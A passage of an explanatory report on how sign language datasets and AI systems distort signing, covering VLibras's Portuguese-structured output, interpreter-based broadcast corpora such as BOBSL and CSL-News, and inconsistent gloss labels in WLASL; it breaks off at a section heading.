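# Bias and cultural misrepresentation in sign language datasets and AI models

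## What does one need to know about sign languages and the AI built for them?

Sign languages are the everyday languages of deaf communities. Signers use their hands, face and body, and each language has its own vocabulary and grammar. Since the 1980s, researchers have tried to build software that identifies signs, translates signing into written text, or turns text into signing by an animated figure. Most of this software now learns from recordings of people signing and can reproduce their biases. Its output may follow the grammar of a spoken language or present the signing of one region or group as universal.

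VLibras, a free tool from the Brazilian government and the Federal University of Paraíba, adds an animated figure to web pages that translates Portuguese text into Libras, Brazilian Sign Language. *Prescriptive and Semantic Analysis of an Automatic Sign Language Translation* (Silva, Sá and colleagues, 2023) examined the output with expert interpreters and found "no actual translation". VLibras had put part of the Libras vocabulary into Portuguese sentence structure. The figure paused excessively on long or complex texts and spelled out words letter by letter even when the basic Libras dictionary has signs for them. The team had first reported this in *When just Ok, is not Ok* (2021). *A tradução da plataforma governamental VLibras e a acessibilidade de surdos* (Oliveira, Gediel and Pires, 2021) ran two academic articles, 3,405 words in all, through the tool and checked every sentence manually.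 It also found that Portuguese syntax dominated and that the tool overused spelling.

Both teams did qualitative studies of VLibras versions from 2023 or earlier, so their results do not establish how well it performs now. In November 2025, Macêdo, Germano and colleagues, in *Hand-Speaking Technology*, counted more than 120,000 websites that use the tool and an average of 100,000 translations a day. Many of its intended users have Portuguese as a second language or read little of it, so Libras signs arranged as Portuguese sentences help them least.

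### Separate languages

VLibras could go wrong in this way because Libras and Portuguese are separate languages. Deaf people around the world also use many sign languages. Google DeepMind's *Putting sign language AI into users' hands* (2026) gives figures of more than 200 sign languages and about 70 million deaf and hard of hearing users. *Sign Language Recognition, Generation, and Translation* (Bragg, Koller and colleagues, 2019) cites the World Federation of the Deaf for a count of more than 300 sign languages. American Sign Language (ASL) and British Sign Language (BSL) are different languages, although the hearing majorities around them both speak English.

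Their grammars differ too. According to *Simultaneous Translation between Sign Languages* (2026), ASL mostly runs subject, verb, object, though signers often move the topic to the front. German Sign Language (DGS) tends to put the verb last. Chinese Sign Language (CSL) allows both orders. It puts a negation before the word it negates, while DGS puts it after. The paper describes a system that starts translating before the signer has finished. Given the CSL for "not cold", the system produced the DGS signs in CSL order. The grammar of one sign language can therefore distort a translation into another, much as a spoken language's grammar can.

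### How signing carries meaning

Linguists describe what the hands do in a sign by handshape, place, movement and orientation (the way the palm and fingers face). Changing any of these can make a different sign. In ASL, a bent index finger has no more meaning by itself than the letter "b" does, but twisting it at the cheek makes the sign APPLE and twisting it beside the eye makes ONION. (The capitals mark a gloss, a written word used as a label for a sign.)

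Much of the grammar of sign languages is expressed through non-manual markers, which are movements of the face, head and torso. In many sign languages, including ASL, raised eyebrows turn a statement into a yes/no question without any change in the hands. Mercanoglu Sincan, Pelykh and colleagues (2027) point out in *Machine Translation for Sign Languages* that a headshake can negate a sentence that contains no sign for "not". Bragg and colleagues mention the ASL sign CUP, where the position of the mouth can show the size of the cup. Software that tracks only the hands misses these markers.

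Signers also use the space in front of them. After naming a person, a signer can point to a spot, which then stands for that person. Later the signer can point or look back to it, or move a verb towards it. Oliveira and colleagues explain that in Libras the verb AJUDAR ("help") moves from the helper to the person being helped, so "I help you" is a single sign. GOSTAR ("like") does not move this way, and "she likes chocolate" is three signs in the same order as the Portuguese words. A word-for-word system would therefore get the chocolate sentence right and the help sentence wrong, so a few simple test sentences are a poor guide to whether a system can handle the grammar.

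In a depicting sign, or classifier construction, the signer chooses a handshape that stands for a class of things and moves it as the thing moves. Bragg and colleagues describe the ASL handshape for vehicles swerving upwards to show a car on a winding hill, or jittering forwards to show a drive over gravel. ASL dictionaries list between 5,000 and 10,000 signs but leave out these constructions, since signers build them on the spot. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues cite an estimate that signs with a fixed dictionary form may make up less than 60 per cent of what people sign.

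Two other features come directly from spoken languages. Fingerspelling represents a written word letter by letter with handshapes, and signers use it mostly for names and technical terms. Mouthing means silently forming a spoken word with the lips while making a sign. It differs from mouth gestures, such as the one that goes with CUP, which don't come from spoken words.

### One sentence in full

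An ASL translation of "A car drives slowly past a person" can combine most of these features. The signer can first name the participants with the ordinary signs PERSON and CAR, then hold up the index finger of one hand to represent the person. The other hand extends the thumb, index and middle fingers, with the thumb on top, which is the ASL handshape for a vehicle. This hand moves slowly past the upright finger. The speed of the movement expresses "slowly" and its path expresses "past", so the signer doesn't need a separate sign for either.

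The signer's face adds meaning at the same time. The eyes can follow the car. If the lips press together and push slightly forward, a mouth gesture that linguists write as "mm", the car is moving at an unhurried pace. Raised eyebrows would turn the sentence into the question "Did a car drive slowly past a person?"

The ASL version uses space to convey facts that the English leaves out. The position of the two hands shows how close the car came and on which side, and the direction the index finger faces shows whether the person could see it coming. A word-for-word rendering, CAR DRIVE SLOW PAST PERSON, keeps the five main words but loses the distance, the direction, the manner and the relation between car and person. It also risks mistranslating "past", since the ASL sign with that label refers to time gone by. Even with better signs, an ASL signer must put the car somewhere, so a system translating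 from English has to supply a location that the text doesn't give.

The vehicle handshape that Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues describe is a flat hand, which is usual in BSL, but another sign language would need different handshapes.

Tests of the main Chinese signing avatars support the worked example. A deaf professor who has advised a technology company on its avatar described the tests in Sixth Tone's *The Promise and Pitfalls of China’s AI Sign Language Interpreters* (2025). The avatars did well on sentences whose word order is similar in signing and in spoken Chinese, but struggled with "fish are swimming in water", a simple sentence in which the signer has to show the fish and the water together.

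### How deaf people come to sign

Children usually learn a language from their parents, but most deaf children have hearing parents, who may not know a sign language when the child is born. Rowley and Cormier (2024), in *Shorter but richer versus longer with less information*, report that 90 to 95 per cent of deaf children are in hearing families. These children are likely to learn most of their signing at school, if they learn it there at all. Bragg and colleagues note that most deaf signers learn in late childhood or adulthood and are typically less fluent as a result. Fluency therefore varies far more among deaf signers than among people who grew up speaking the same language.

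School policy has shaped sign languages. Britain's first school for deaf children opened in Edinburgh in 1760, and its teachers probably signed in English word order. In 1880 an international congress of educators in Milan resolved that deaf children should learn through speech, and for almost a century afterwards British schools rarely taught in sign language. BSL survived in deaf clubs and families. Rowley and Cormier link this history to present-day differences between age groups in signs, mouthing and fingerspelling.

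Constant contact with English has also produced mixed ways of signing. In Sign Supported English, people use BSL signs with mostly English grammar, which they often convey by mouthing. Signed English also has signs for grammatical words such as articles. American educators invented signs for "was" and for endings such as "-ing". Signed English can be slow because English and BSL do not divide meaning into words and signs in the same way. For example, "I ask you" is one sign in BSL, while "weapon" takes two or more. Teachers who speak and sign at the same time often drop some of the signs. China has an equivalent of Signed English, called Signed Chinese. According to Sixth Tone, most deaf Chinese people sign somewhere between Signed Chinese and the natural sign language.

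English influence does not make signing defective. Every BSL signer fingerspells, and how much English signers mix in depends on how well they know it and whom they are addressing. Rowley and Cormier studied interviews with 121 deaf BSL signers and found that the line people draw between BSL and Sign Supported English depends a good deal on history and politics, as well as on grammar. The British Deaf Association declines to promote Sign Supported English but acknowledges that BSL and English are always in contact. A dataset without mixed signing would also misrepresent deaf people.

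A system like VLibras is flawed because it gives users no choice. A deaf signer can follow English structure more closely with one friend than with another. When software produces only spoken-language structure and its makers label the result Libras, users have no alternative, and hearing onlookers cannot tell that the signing follows the structure of a spoken language.

### Recognition, translation and production

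Sign recognition means identifying signs in video. In the simplest version, a model receives a clip of one sign and chooses from a fixed list. The model learns this from a dataset, which here means a collection of recordings with labels that state what each contains. One example is ASL Citizen, which has 52 people signing a vocabulary of 2,731 signs. Continuous recognition is harder because the model must turn an unbroken stretch of signing, in which each sign blends into the next, into a series of glosses. In both versions the model can only output what is on its list, which won't include a depicting sign that a signer has just built.

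Sign translation turns signing into written text in a spoken language. Researchers compare systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of test examples with an agreed way of scoring. For years the standard one was Phoenix14T, about 8,000 sentences from German television weather forecasts, signed by nine interpreters. A good score on it is weak evidence of how well a system would handle an ordinary conversation between deaf people. Many recent systems rely on pretraining, in which the model first learns general patterns from a large body of data with few or no labels, then trains on a smaller labelled set for the task. Some build on language models that have already learned from huge amounts of written text. This makes the output more fluent, and it also gives the system extensive knowledge of spoken languages before it has trained on any signing.

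Translation has improved quickly. In August 2026 Google DeepMind released SL2T, which lets people dictate to a phone in ASL. It trained the model on more than 100,000 hours of data from over 50 sign languages, about a quarter of it ASL. The largest dataset that Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues list has 3,207 hours. Software on the phone extracts pose landmarks, the coordinates of points on the hands, face and body, and the model translates these, rather than the video itself, into text without using glosses. On FLEURS-ASL, a benchmark for translation from ASL into English, SL2T scored 70 on BLEURT, a trained model that rates how close a translation comes in meaning to a reference. This was well above any earlier reported result, and SL2T had not been trained on the benchmark's examples. The errors that Google DeepMind lists mostly involve features described above. In a sentence about a feathered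 bird of prey, the model translated the quickly fingerspelled "prey" as "grey" and left out the claws, which the signer had shown with a depicting sign.

More hours of video do not guarantee better examples of signing. Linguists at Gallaudet University, a Washington, D.C., university for deaf and hard of hearing students, warn in *ASL and AI tools* that much of the ASL online comes from people who learned it late and do not use it daily. Some of it is homework that students uploaded for their ASL classes, and some comes from interpreters at news briefings. The linguists advise developers not to train on either.

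Sign production converts text into signing, performed on screen by an animated figure or a realistic synthetic person. The older method converts the text into a string of glosses, looks up or generates a movement for each, and joins the movements. This takes few resources, but it reduces signing to a single sequence and loses whatever the glosses leave out. Newer systems learn units of movement directly from recordings. The results are hard to judge because the field has no agreed measure of whether generated signing is natural or even comprehensible. One common check uses a model to translate the signing back into text and compares that text with the original. Signing that a deaf person finds unnatural may still pass this check.

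### Two kinds of bias

In this report, "bias" refers to two distortions. One is spoken-language structure, in which a system's data, labels or output follow the grammar of a spoken language where the intended users would follow the grammar of their sign language. CAR DRIVE SLOW PAST PERSON is an example if it is presented as ASL. The same string might accurately record one person's mixed signing, so the test is whether the spoken-language influence matches the way the intended users sign.

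A system makes a regional or cultural assumption when it treats the signing or customs of one group as the norm for a whole language or for deaf people in general. Sign languages, like spoken languages, have varieties, such as Black ASL. According to a report in Sixth Tone, the Beijing sign for "enthusiastic" (*jījí* in Mandarin) is the sign for "chicken", because the two words sound alike in speech, while Shanghai signers show two flames in front of the chest. A developer who took the Beijing sign as standard would misrepresent Shanghai signers and build a sign based on the sound of spoken Mandarin into the system.

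## How does interpreted signing bring spoken-language structure into the data?

Broadcasters in many countries show a sign language interpreter in a corner of the screen and subtitle the same programme. This gives researchers thousands of hours of signing with matching text, so they don't have to film anyone. But every sentence in such a collection began as speech, and an interpreter turned it into signing, often at a newsreader's pace.

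*Systemic Biases in Sign Language AI Research* (Desai, De Meulder and colleagues, 2024) points out that most interpreters are hearing and may not sign the way deaf communities do. According to *Reconsidering Sentence-Level Sign Language Translation* (2024), non-native signers tend to follow the syntax of the spoken language around them. Native signers often express the same idea quite differently, using space and what they have already established in the conversation. Interpreting also adds pressures that affect even native signers.

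### Signing while listening

An interpreter working live signs one sentence while listening to the next. Albanie, Varol and colleagues (2021), in *BBC-Oxford British Sign Language Dataset*, measured how far the signing lagged behind the speech in BOBSL, their collection of BBC programmes with BSL interpreters. The average lag was 2.7 seconds in 16 episodes that annotators aligned by hand.

A delay that short leaves interpreters little time to reorder a sentence. In "A car drives slowly past a person", the person comes last. An ASL signer describing this scene without an English source can place the person first and then move the hand representing the car past them. An interpreter who signs the words as they arrive has already shown the car driving before hearing about the person. Waiting for the end of the sentence would help, but the interpreter would then have to remember the start of the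 next sentence while signing this one. Staying close to the English order is easier, and more tempting the faster the speaker talks.

Interpreters also leave things out. The BOBSL annotators noticed that the signing often does not convey every word in the subtitles, and interpreters may skip information that viewers can see in the picture. *With interpreters is content more important than accuracy* (Howlett, 2018) describes a speech at a meeting with captions and a BSL interpreter. The interpreter reduced the opening to a friendly greeting and a hope for better politics, less than half of the English. Howlett, who is deaf, argued that the BSL still contained everything necessary. Although this may be good interpreting, a model trained on such a pair has to produce words that nobody signed.

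Mouthing is a normal part of BSL. Albanie and colleagues cite a study in which it accompanied more than two-thirds of signs. Interpreters differ in how much they mouth, however, and the team's labelling of BOBSL favoured those who mouth most clearly. Lip-reading software searched for subtitle words on the interpreters' lips and labelled the signs made at those moments. A second method, which compared the signing with dictionary videos, produced about seven times as many labels, but the team chose its 2,281 words for sign recognition from those the lip-reading software had found repeatedly. Signs that people usually make with a mouth gesture or a still mouth were less likely to be included.

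The source material also differs from conversation because newsreaders and documentary narrators read prepared text. The BOBSL interpreters all use the same formal register, with little of the regional vocabulary that linguists have recorded in BSL. Albanie and colleagues cite research suggesting that interpreting reduces differences between forms of a language.

Finally, the delay makes the text line up less well with the signing. When the team kept each sentence at the time it was spoken, only 40 per cent of video frames in the test episodes had the right sentence attached. Shifting every sentence by 2.7 seconds raised this to 62 per cent, and a model trained to align them reached 70 per cent. A single shift can't fix the problem because the delay varies from sentence to sentence.

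### How researchers built the collections

The largest broadcast collections have far more hours than the corpora that linguists recorded to study how deaf people converse. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues give these figures:

| Dataset | Language | Source of the signing | Signers | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix14T | DGS | Television weather forecasts | 9 | 11 |
| BOBSL | BSL | BBC programmes | 39 | 1,467 |
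| CSL-News | CSL | Television news | Not reported | 1,985 |
| BSL Corpus | BSL | Recordings for linguistic research | 249 | 125 |
| Corpus NGT | Sign Language of the Netherlands (NGT) | Recordings for linguistic research | 100 | 72 |
| DGS Corpus | DGS | Recordings for linguistic research | 330 | 50 |

The three broadcast collections have 14 times as many hours of video as the three research corpora, but far fewer signers per hour. The average BOBSL interpreter appears for almost 38 hours, compared with half an hour for the average BSL Corpus signer. A few interpreters account for a large share of BOBSL, so a model trained on it learns a great deal about how those few people sign.

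Phoenix14T, also written PHOENIX-2014T, grew out of a three-hour collection of German weather forecasts released in 2012. The 2018 version includes glosses and German text and covers roughly 1,000 different signs. *FLEURS-ASL* (Tanzer, 2025) describes the signing as live interpretation by hearing people.

BOBSL exists partly because the UK regulator requires broadcasters to air a minimum amount of accessible programming. The BBC supplied 1,962 episodes from 426 shows, mostly factual, broadcast between 2007 and 2020. The researchers cropped each video to the square containing the interpreter. This removed most of the picture, including things the interpreter may not have signed because viewers could see them.

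In *Uni-Sign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built the CSL-News dataset from four news programmes on three Chinese stations, with about two-thirds of the footage coming from the national news channel CCTV-13. Software transcribed the speech and cut the video at punctuation marks such as commas, which gave 751,320 clips averaging 9.5 seconds. This method relies on the signing staying closely in time with the speech. If these signers trail the speech by as much as the BBC's interpreters do, more than a quarter of an average clip shows signing that belongs to the previous clip. The average clip also has 40 Chinese characters, or more than four a second, which is a lot to interpret.

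Smaller projects use the same method. Niu, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *A Hong Kong Sign Language Corpus Collected from Sign-interpreted TV News*, gathered 16 hours of footage from seven months of one programme. Two interpreters did all the signing, one of them almost three-quarters of it. Most of the process is automatic, and the team suggests repeating it for any sign language with interpreted broadcasts.

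### Translations prepared from written English

Two newer ASL datasets avoid the time pressure of live television but still start from English. FLEURS-ASL, the benchmark Google DeepMind used to report SL2T's score, takes its sentences from English Wikipedia. Five Certified Deaf Interpreters (certified interpreters who are deaf or hard of hearing) translated 1,749 of them into seven and a half hours of video. They spent five to six hours preparing for each hour they recorded. Tanzer checked the work of the two fastest interpreters and asked for new recordings where they had accidentally left out details.

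The interpreters were told to sign as naturally as possible and to let one sentence flow into the next, but to keep the sentences in their original order. Tanzer acknowledges that this limited how far they could organise the information in ways natural to ASL. Someone explaining the same subject in ASL from scratch might start with a different fact or set up the signing space for several sentences at once. A high score on FLEURS-ASL is good evidence that a model can translate careful ASL versions of encyclopedia articles, but weaker evidence of how well it would translate a casual conversation between two deaf people.

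ASL STEM Wiki contains 254 Wikipedia articles on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) that certified interpreters translated into ASL, according to *How Pragmatics Shape Articulation* (Imai, Kezar and colleagues, 2025). It includes technical signs that are rare in everyday recordings, but its content also comes from written English.

### How much of the research relies on interpreters

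Desai and four colleagues, all deaf or hard of hearing, searched the preprint server arXiv for computer science papers from January 2021 to November 2023 that contained the term "sign language", and found 222. Two of them checked each abstract, and a third broke any tie. They kept work on AI that takes signing as its input and excluded reviews, theses, papers not in English and work on generating signing, which left 137. They then dropped 26 papers from 2021 and 2022 that had not been formally published, but kept unpublished ones from 2023 because these might still have been under review. Ten of the remaining 111 turned out not to fit, leaving 101.

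Two annotators coded each paper, and a third settled disagreements. They recorded the researchers' justification for the work, the datasets used, the model's inputs and outputs, and the earlier models it built on.

The 101 papers used 43 public datasets. Sixteen of these had only deaf or hard of hearing contributors, eleven had a mixture and three had only interpreters. The creators of twelve did not specify the contributors' qualifications. Researchers chose the three interpreter-only datasets most often, and 41 of the 60 papers on continuous signing used them. Albanie and colleagues had discussed the effects of translation in their paper on BOBSL, but most researchers who used the interpreter-only datasets did not.

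The figure of 41 shows how common these datasets were but not how much they distorted each model, and some of the 41 papers may have used other data as well. It probably understates the amount of translated signing, because the audit sorted datasets by who signed and not by where the content came from. For example, Tanzer notes that in How2Sign, a studio collection of instructional videos in ASL, both hearing interpreters and deaf signers translated the content live after looking it over once. A deaf person translating English at speed faces some of the same pressures as an interpreter on television.

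Dataset creators who recruit only deaf signers still have to decide which ones. Desai and colleagues audited two collections of single ASL signs, ASL Citizen and Sem-Lex, whose creators set out to recruit "fluent" deaf signers. The Sem-Lex team defined fluent signers as people who had acquired a sign language in childhood. Since most deaf children have hearing parents, this excludes many of the people who would use the technology. ASL Citizen's creators recruited from "trusted groups" without explaining what these were. Two members of Desai's team had worked on ASL Citizen.

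The audit covers 2021 to 2023, and researchers have since found other sources. YouTube-SL-25, a collection of web video, has 3,207 hours in 25 sign languages from about 3,000 signers. *OneSign* (2026) introduced CSL-OpenWorld, 100,458 Chinese Sign Language videos from online platforms, as an alternative to what it calls the "highly formalized and linguistically constrained" broadcasts in CSL-News. But CSL-News, the largest of the broadcast collections, also came out after the audit, and in 2026 Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues still described most large-scale data as broadcast interpretation. Their figures suggest a more even split, since the three broadcast collections in the table total 3,463 hours, only a little more than YouTube-SL-25. A new count of papers would be needed to show whether researchers' choices of data have changed as much as the supply of data.

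### What deaf viewers make of interpreted news

Deaf viewers can find interpreted signing hard to follow, which suggests that it differs from the signing of deaf communities. The most detailed evidence comes from Flanders, where a hearing interpreter signs the evening news live on the public broadcaster VRT. Dhoest and Rijckaert (2021), in *News ‘with’ or ‘in’ sign language*, interviewed 20 deaf viewers, who said they had trouble understanding the interpreted news, mostly because of the interpreters' signing. The fuller Dutch report, *Het Journaal met of in VGT* (Rijckaert and Dhoest, 2020), lists complaints including the influence of Dutch on the interpreters' Flemish Sign Language (VGT), errors in vocabulary and grammar, omissions, high speed and unfinished fingerspelling.

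Viewers better understood the children's news, which has deaf interpreters but also a simpler format. The researchers then produced a 15-minute news summary with a deaf presenter and showed it to the same 20 people. All of them preferred it and found its signing clearer, more correct and less influenced by Dutch. The summary was also slower, had fewer items and showed fingerspelled words as text on screen, so the presenter's language can't account for the whole improvement. These were viewers' judgements, and nobody measured how often the interpreters followed Dutch word order.

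Deaf viewers in China have similar complaints. Xiao and Li (2013), in *Sign language interpreting on Chinese TV*, surveyed deaf people about interpreted programmes, which received low ratings. More than 170 channels were showing such programmes at the time. Tang, Chang and colleagues (2023) cite a survey of more than 10,000 deaf people in China in which only about 8 per cent could effectively understand the interpreting on official television news. The reason given was its use of Signed Chinese. This is a serious concern for CSL-News, which consists of television news, although the survey did not test its clips.

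During the COVID-19 epidemic, Sun Yan'e, a deaf influencer in Dalian, posted videos in her community's "natural" sign language to help deaf people deal with misinformation. China Daily contrasted her with television interpreters, who keep a solemn face and an upright posture. A model trained on such interpreters will get fewer examples of the non-manual markers it needs to learn.

Poor comprehension is still an imperfect measure of the signing, because some of the Flemish viewers' difficulty came from not knowing the background to the stories, and some from having too much to look at on screen. Wehrmeyer (2015), in *Comprehension of television news signed language interpreters*, asked 360 deaf adults what made news interpreted into South African Sign Language hard to follow, and also considered how their answers related to the audience's profile.

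### What motion capture shows

Imai and colleagues compared kinds of signing by measuring movement. They recorded two fluent deaf ASL signers, a biology lecturer and a student, using 18 cameras and 73 markers on the fingers, hands and body. The student made 77 biology signs one at a time. The two then discussed cells, genetics and photosynthesis for eight and a half minutes, and 17 of the 77 signs came up again. For each sign, the team measured how much space it took up, how long it lasted, how far and how fast the hands moved, and how high they were.

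In the conversation, the lecturer's signs were on average 24.6 per cent shorter in duration than the isolated versions, and the student's were 44.6 per cent shorter. The hands mostly travelled less far but were no lower. The student supplied the isolated versions for both comparisons, so part of the lecturer's figure may reflect a difference between the two signers. Neither percentage involves interpreters.

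The team did include interpreters in its test of whether signs shrink with repetition. It compared the conversation with 20 interpreted sentences from ASL STEM Wiki and a recorded lecture by the same lecturer. As the lecturer repeated signs in the conversation, several parts of the left hand and arm took up less space and moved shorter distances. The lecture showed little of this. For the interpreters, all the space and distance correlations that the team could calculate were in the direction of shrinking, but only one was statistically significant. The interpreter footage was ordinary video, and the software failed to locate the fingers of the left hand. The study is evidence that conversation differs from isolated signing and from lecturing, but it doesn't establish how much conversation differs from interpreting.

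The paper also reports a correlation of 0.279 between repetition and shorter duration, and concludes from it that signs became about 27.9 per cent shorter. A correlation shows how consistently two things change together, so that percentage can't be derived from it.

The team also tested whether existing models could find specific signs in the recordings. SignCLIP, which was trained on dictionary videos and other isolated signs, had a top-50 recall of 0.214 on the interpreted articles, 0.171 on the lecture and zero on the conversation. But in the conversation the signers wore black motion-capture suits and sat at an angle to the camera, which would make their signs harder for the model to recognize whatever their style of signing. The dialogue includes only one pair of signers and lasts less than nine minutes, and the team calls the work a case study.

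### The case for using interpreted signing

The main argument for interpreted signing is that little else exists at that scale. After more than a decade of work, annotators have labelled only a small part of the BSL Corpus. Signing that began in a sign language and comes with a translation is rarer still. *Mediapi-RGB*, a paper on a French Sign Language dataset, mentions earlier releases of 19 hours in Swiss German Sign Language and 27 hours in French Sign Language. Before CSL-News, the largest Chinese dataset had 23 hours. Albanie and colleagues point out that broadcast interpreters are highly proficient signers, and BOBSL covers subjects from horror dramas to gardening.

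Some interpreters are deaf. The BBC gets its interpreting from Red Bee Media, whose deaf interpreters sign live programmes by working from the subtitles, so BOBSL may well include deaf signers. *(Deaf) Interpreters on television* describes a 2011 experiment in which VRT, the Flemish broadcaster, tried out a deaf and a hearing interpreter. In the United States, a Certified Deaf Interpreter's usual work includes turning a hearing interpreter's ASL into more natural ASL, with fuller use of the face and body. Using more deaf interpreters would therefore address part of the problem, though not the time pressure. Rijckaert and Dhoest found that the BBC's deaf interpreters had a clear advantage in language but still struggled with the pace of live broadcasts.

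Web video offers many more signers, with 2,519 in YouTube-ASL compared with 39 in BOBSL. YouTube-ASL's 984 hours include people who have never worked in a television studio. But the warning from Gallaudet's linguists about late learners, homework and interpreted briefings also applies to web video, so a video from the web does not necessarily show how deaf people sign to each other.

Television could supply better material if programmes began in a sign language. In a news summary from the Swedish broadcaster SVT, a deaf presenter signs the news and a hearing editor provides the voice-over, so the spoken language is the translation. Rijckaert and Dhoest recommended a similar summary with a deaf presenter for Flanders.

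Researchers could use existing recordings to answer the question that the motion-capture study left open. *Crossing boundaries* describes a set of corpora for French Belgian Sign Language. One contains dialogue between deaf signers with written French translations, and another contains the work of hearing interpreters between that sign language and French. Researchers could count how often each group follows French word order, uses depicting signs or sets up places in the signing space.

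## What is lost when signs are labelled with written words?

Sign languages have no widely used written form, so researchers who want to count or compare the signs in a recording need another way to write them down. Most use glosses, usually the base form of a spoken-language word for each sign. Müller, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses*, give an example from Swiss German Sign Language: KINDER FREUEN WARUM FERIEN NÄHER-KOMMEN, or in English CHILDREN REJOICE WHY HOLIDAYS APPROACHING. The sentence means "The children are happy because the holidays are approaching". The glosses show that the signer used a sign meaning "why" where German and English use "because", a difference that a translation would hide.

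Deaf people do not generally read or write glosses in daily life, and there is no standard system for writing them. Each research project sets its own conventions to suit its questions.

### Glosses with and without the video

For *Lexical frequency in British Sign Language conversation*, Cormier, Fenlon and colleagues (2011) labelled 24,864 signs from conversations in the BSL Corpus. They gave each conventional sign its own gloss, the English word that fitted it best, and listed other English equivalents in a database. When a signer modified a sign for grammatical reasons, the gloss stayed the same unless the meaning changed. Other labels began with a code, such as PT for a pointing sign or FS for a fingerspelled word (FS:TWININGS). The annotation software linked every gloss to its exact moment in the video, so anyone who doubts a label can watch the sign. The team used the labels to count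 the signs and found that the most common, at 6.9 per cent of the total, was a point at the signer's own chest, meaning "I" or "me".

A gloss without the video gives the reader an English word but doesn't show what the sign looked like. Desai and colleagues call this problem the "tyranny of glossing", a phrase from Julie Hochgesang, a linguist on their team. *Tyranny of Glossing Revisited*, the abstract of a talk on the subject, recommends publishing more video and linking to the original recordings. Computers need glosses to process signed data, and the abstract treats glosses that a database keeps consistent as essential for now.

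In AI research, the gloss is often also the training target. Recognition models are trained to match the annotators' glosses, so they are not trained to pick up anything the gloss leaves out, such as the speed of a movement. Desai and colleagues audited 101 papers and found that 51 relied on glosses. Of these, 30 used only glosses, 17 also used translations, and four also used other descriptions, such as the form of the signs. Almost none explained how their gloss system worked.

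### One label for two signs, two labels for one sign

WLASL (Word-Level American Sign Language) shows how glosses go wrong when nobody links them to signs. For *Word-level Deep Sign Language Recognition from Video*, Li, Rodriguez Opazo and colleagues (2019) gathered 68,129 videos from 20 websites, including online dictionaries and YouTube tutorials whose titles clearly named the sign. They removed videos whose gloss had more than two English words, and glosses with fewer than seven videos. The final dataset has 21,083 videos of 119 signers under 2,000 glosses.

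English words do not match ASL signs one to one, so labels from video titles are unreliable. Desai and colleagues found that WLASL uses the gloss PRESENT for two different ASL signs, one for a gift and one for the present time. The signs share a label only because the English words are spelled the same. WLASL also has two glosses, DORM and DORMITORY, for the same sign.

Neidle, Opoku and colleagues (2022), in *Resources for Computer-Based Sign Recognition from Video*, call inconsistent glosses pervasive. In WLASL, the gloss CLOSE covers the signs for both "shut" and "near", and MEAN covers those for "signify" and "unkind". The annotators wrongly marked the two MEAN signs as dialect variants. One sign appears as both LADY and WOMAN, and another as COP, POLICE and POLICEMAN. Some identical videos also appear under different glosses.

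WLASL's limit of two English words per label is also a fault, as Neidle and Ballard (2022) point out in *Why Alternative Gloss Labels Will Increase the Value of the WLASL Dataset*. The number of words in a translation reflects English rather than the sign. "I ask you" is three words in English but one sign in BSL, and such a rule would remove any ASL sign labelled that way.

The database ASL-LEX avoids the PRESENT problem by numbering its glosses, so that each label belongs to a single sign. BOW_1 is the sign for a hair ornament and BOW_2 is the sign for the archery weapon, though both labels still borrow an English word. ASL Citizen and Sem-Lex, which are newer than WLASL, both use this system. WLASL took some of its videos from ASL-LEX, but it merged labels from 20 websites by their English wording, which loses distinctions of this kind.

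If half the videos of a sign are labelled DORM and half DORMITORY, with no visible difference between them, a model that recognises the sign every time will still be marked wrong about half the time. Where one gloss covers two signs, the model has to learn two different movements as a single category, and WLASL has only 10.5 videos per gloss on average. A user who sees the output PRESENT then has to guess which sign the model recognised.

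Neidle and colleagues think the labels partly explain WLASL's low early results. The best model had the right gloss among its first ten guesses less than 63 per cent of the time. Duplicate labels probably account for little of that shortfall, because a model can use its ten guesses to cover COP, POLICE and POLICEMAN. Neidle and colleagues have since written consistent glosses for 19,672 of the videos.

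Faulty labels can also make a new method look better than it is. Zuo and colleagues (2023) argued that similarity between the English meanings of glosses can help a model recognise signs, since signs with related meanings sometimes look alike. Desai and colleagues note that the evidence came mainly from datasets like WLASL. The method may have been compensating for duplicate labels like DORM and DORMITORY instead of using a property of sign languages.

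Researchers cannot easily compare models that use different gloss systems. *ASL Citizen* (2023) compared its model with one trained on WLASL, but the same English gloss could refer to different signs in the two models. To make the test fair, it used only the 1,075 of its 2,731 glosses that matched, and an author fluent in ASL checked a sample of 100.

*Sign Language Recognition in the Age of LLMs* (2026) lists WLASL among the most widely used collections of single ASL signs and reports a best accuracy of 89.97 per cent on the dataset's 300 most frequent glosses. That figure measures how well a model reproduces WLASL's labels, including any faulty ones. Other researchers correct the labels first, as in *MHB* (2025), which combined six ASL sources and changed some WLASL glosses to match the rest.

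### What one gloss line leaves out

Consistent labels would stop a model confusing one sign with another, but a sentence contains more than its list of signs. The ASL question "Did a car drive slowly past a person?" uses the signs PERSON and CAR, then a depicting sign in which a vehicle handshape moves past an upright index finger. An annotator using the simple glosses typical of a recognition dataset might write:

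PERSON CAR VEHICLE-PASS

The line omits most of what the signer's face and hands added:

| What the signer does | Meaning missing from the gloss line |
|---|---|
| Raises the eyebrows | This is a question |
| Moves the vehicle hand slowly, with the "mm" mouth gesture | The car was travelling at an unhurried pace |
| Keeps the index finger upright while the other hand moves | The person is what the car passed |
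| Sets the hands a certain distance apart, on a certain side | How close the car came, and on which side |
| Turns the index finger to face one way | Whether the person could see the car coming |

Someone who had only the glosses would probably translate them as the statement "A car passed a person". Linguists can record much more by adding separate lines for the eyebrows, the mouth and each hand. Neidle and colleagues maintain a corpus of ASL sentences that includes facial movements and grammatical markings. But each added line takes expert time, and most datasets for training AI have only glosses or subtitles. Müller and colleagues found that the glosses in Phoenix14T, the German weather dataset, covered mostly the hands, with mouthing the only exception.

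*Bridging Sign and Spoken Languages* (Guo, Li and Cohn, 2025) includes an example of this loss from Phoenix14T. The German forecast predicts that there will temporarily also be freezing rain in the northwest and west. The gloss, translated into English, is REGION ALSO FROST RAIN WITH FROST. It has no word for "temporarily", and REGION does not identify the northwest or west. The interpreter may have shown the area by signing in a particular place, or may have left it out. A reader cannot tell which from the glosses, and a model that translates them has no basis for writing "northwest".

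### How much signing this affects

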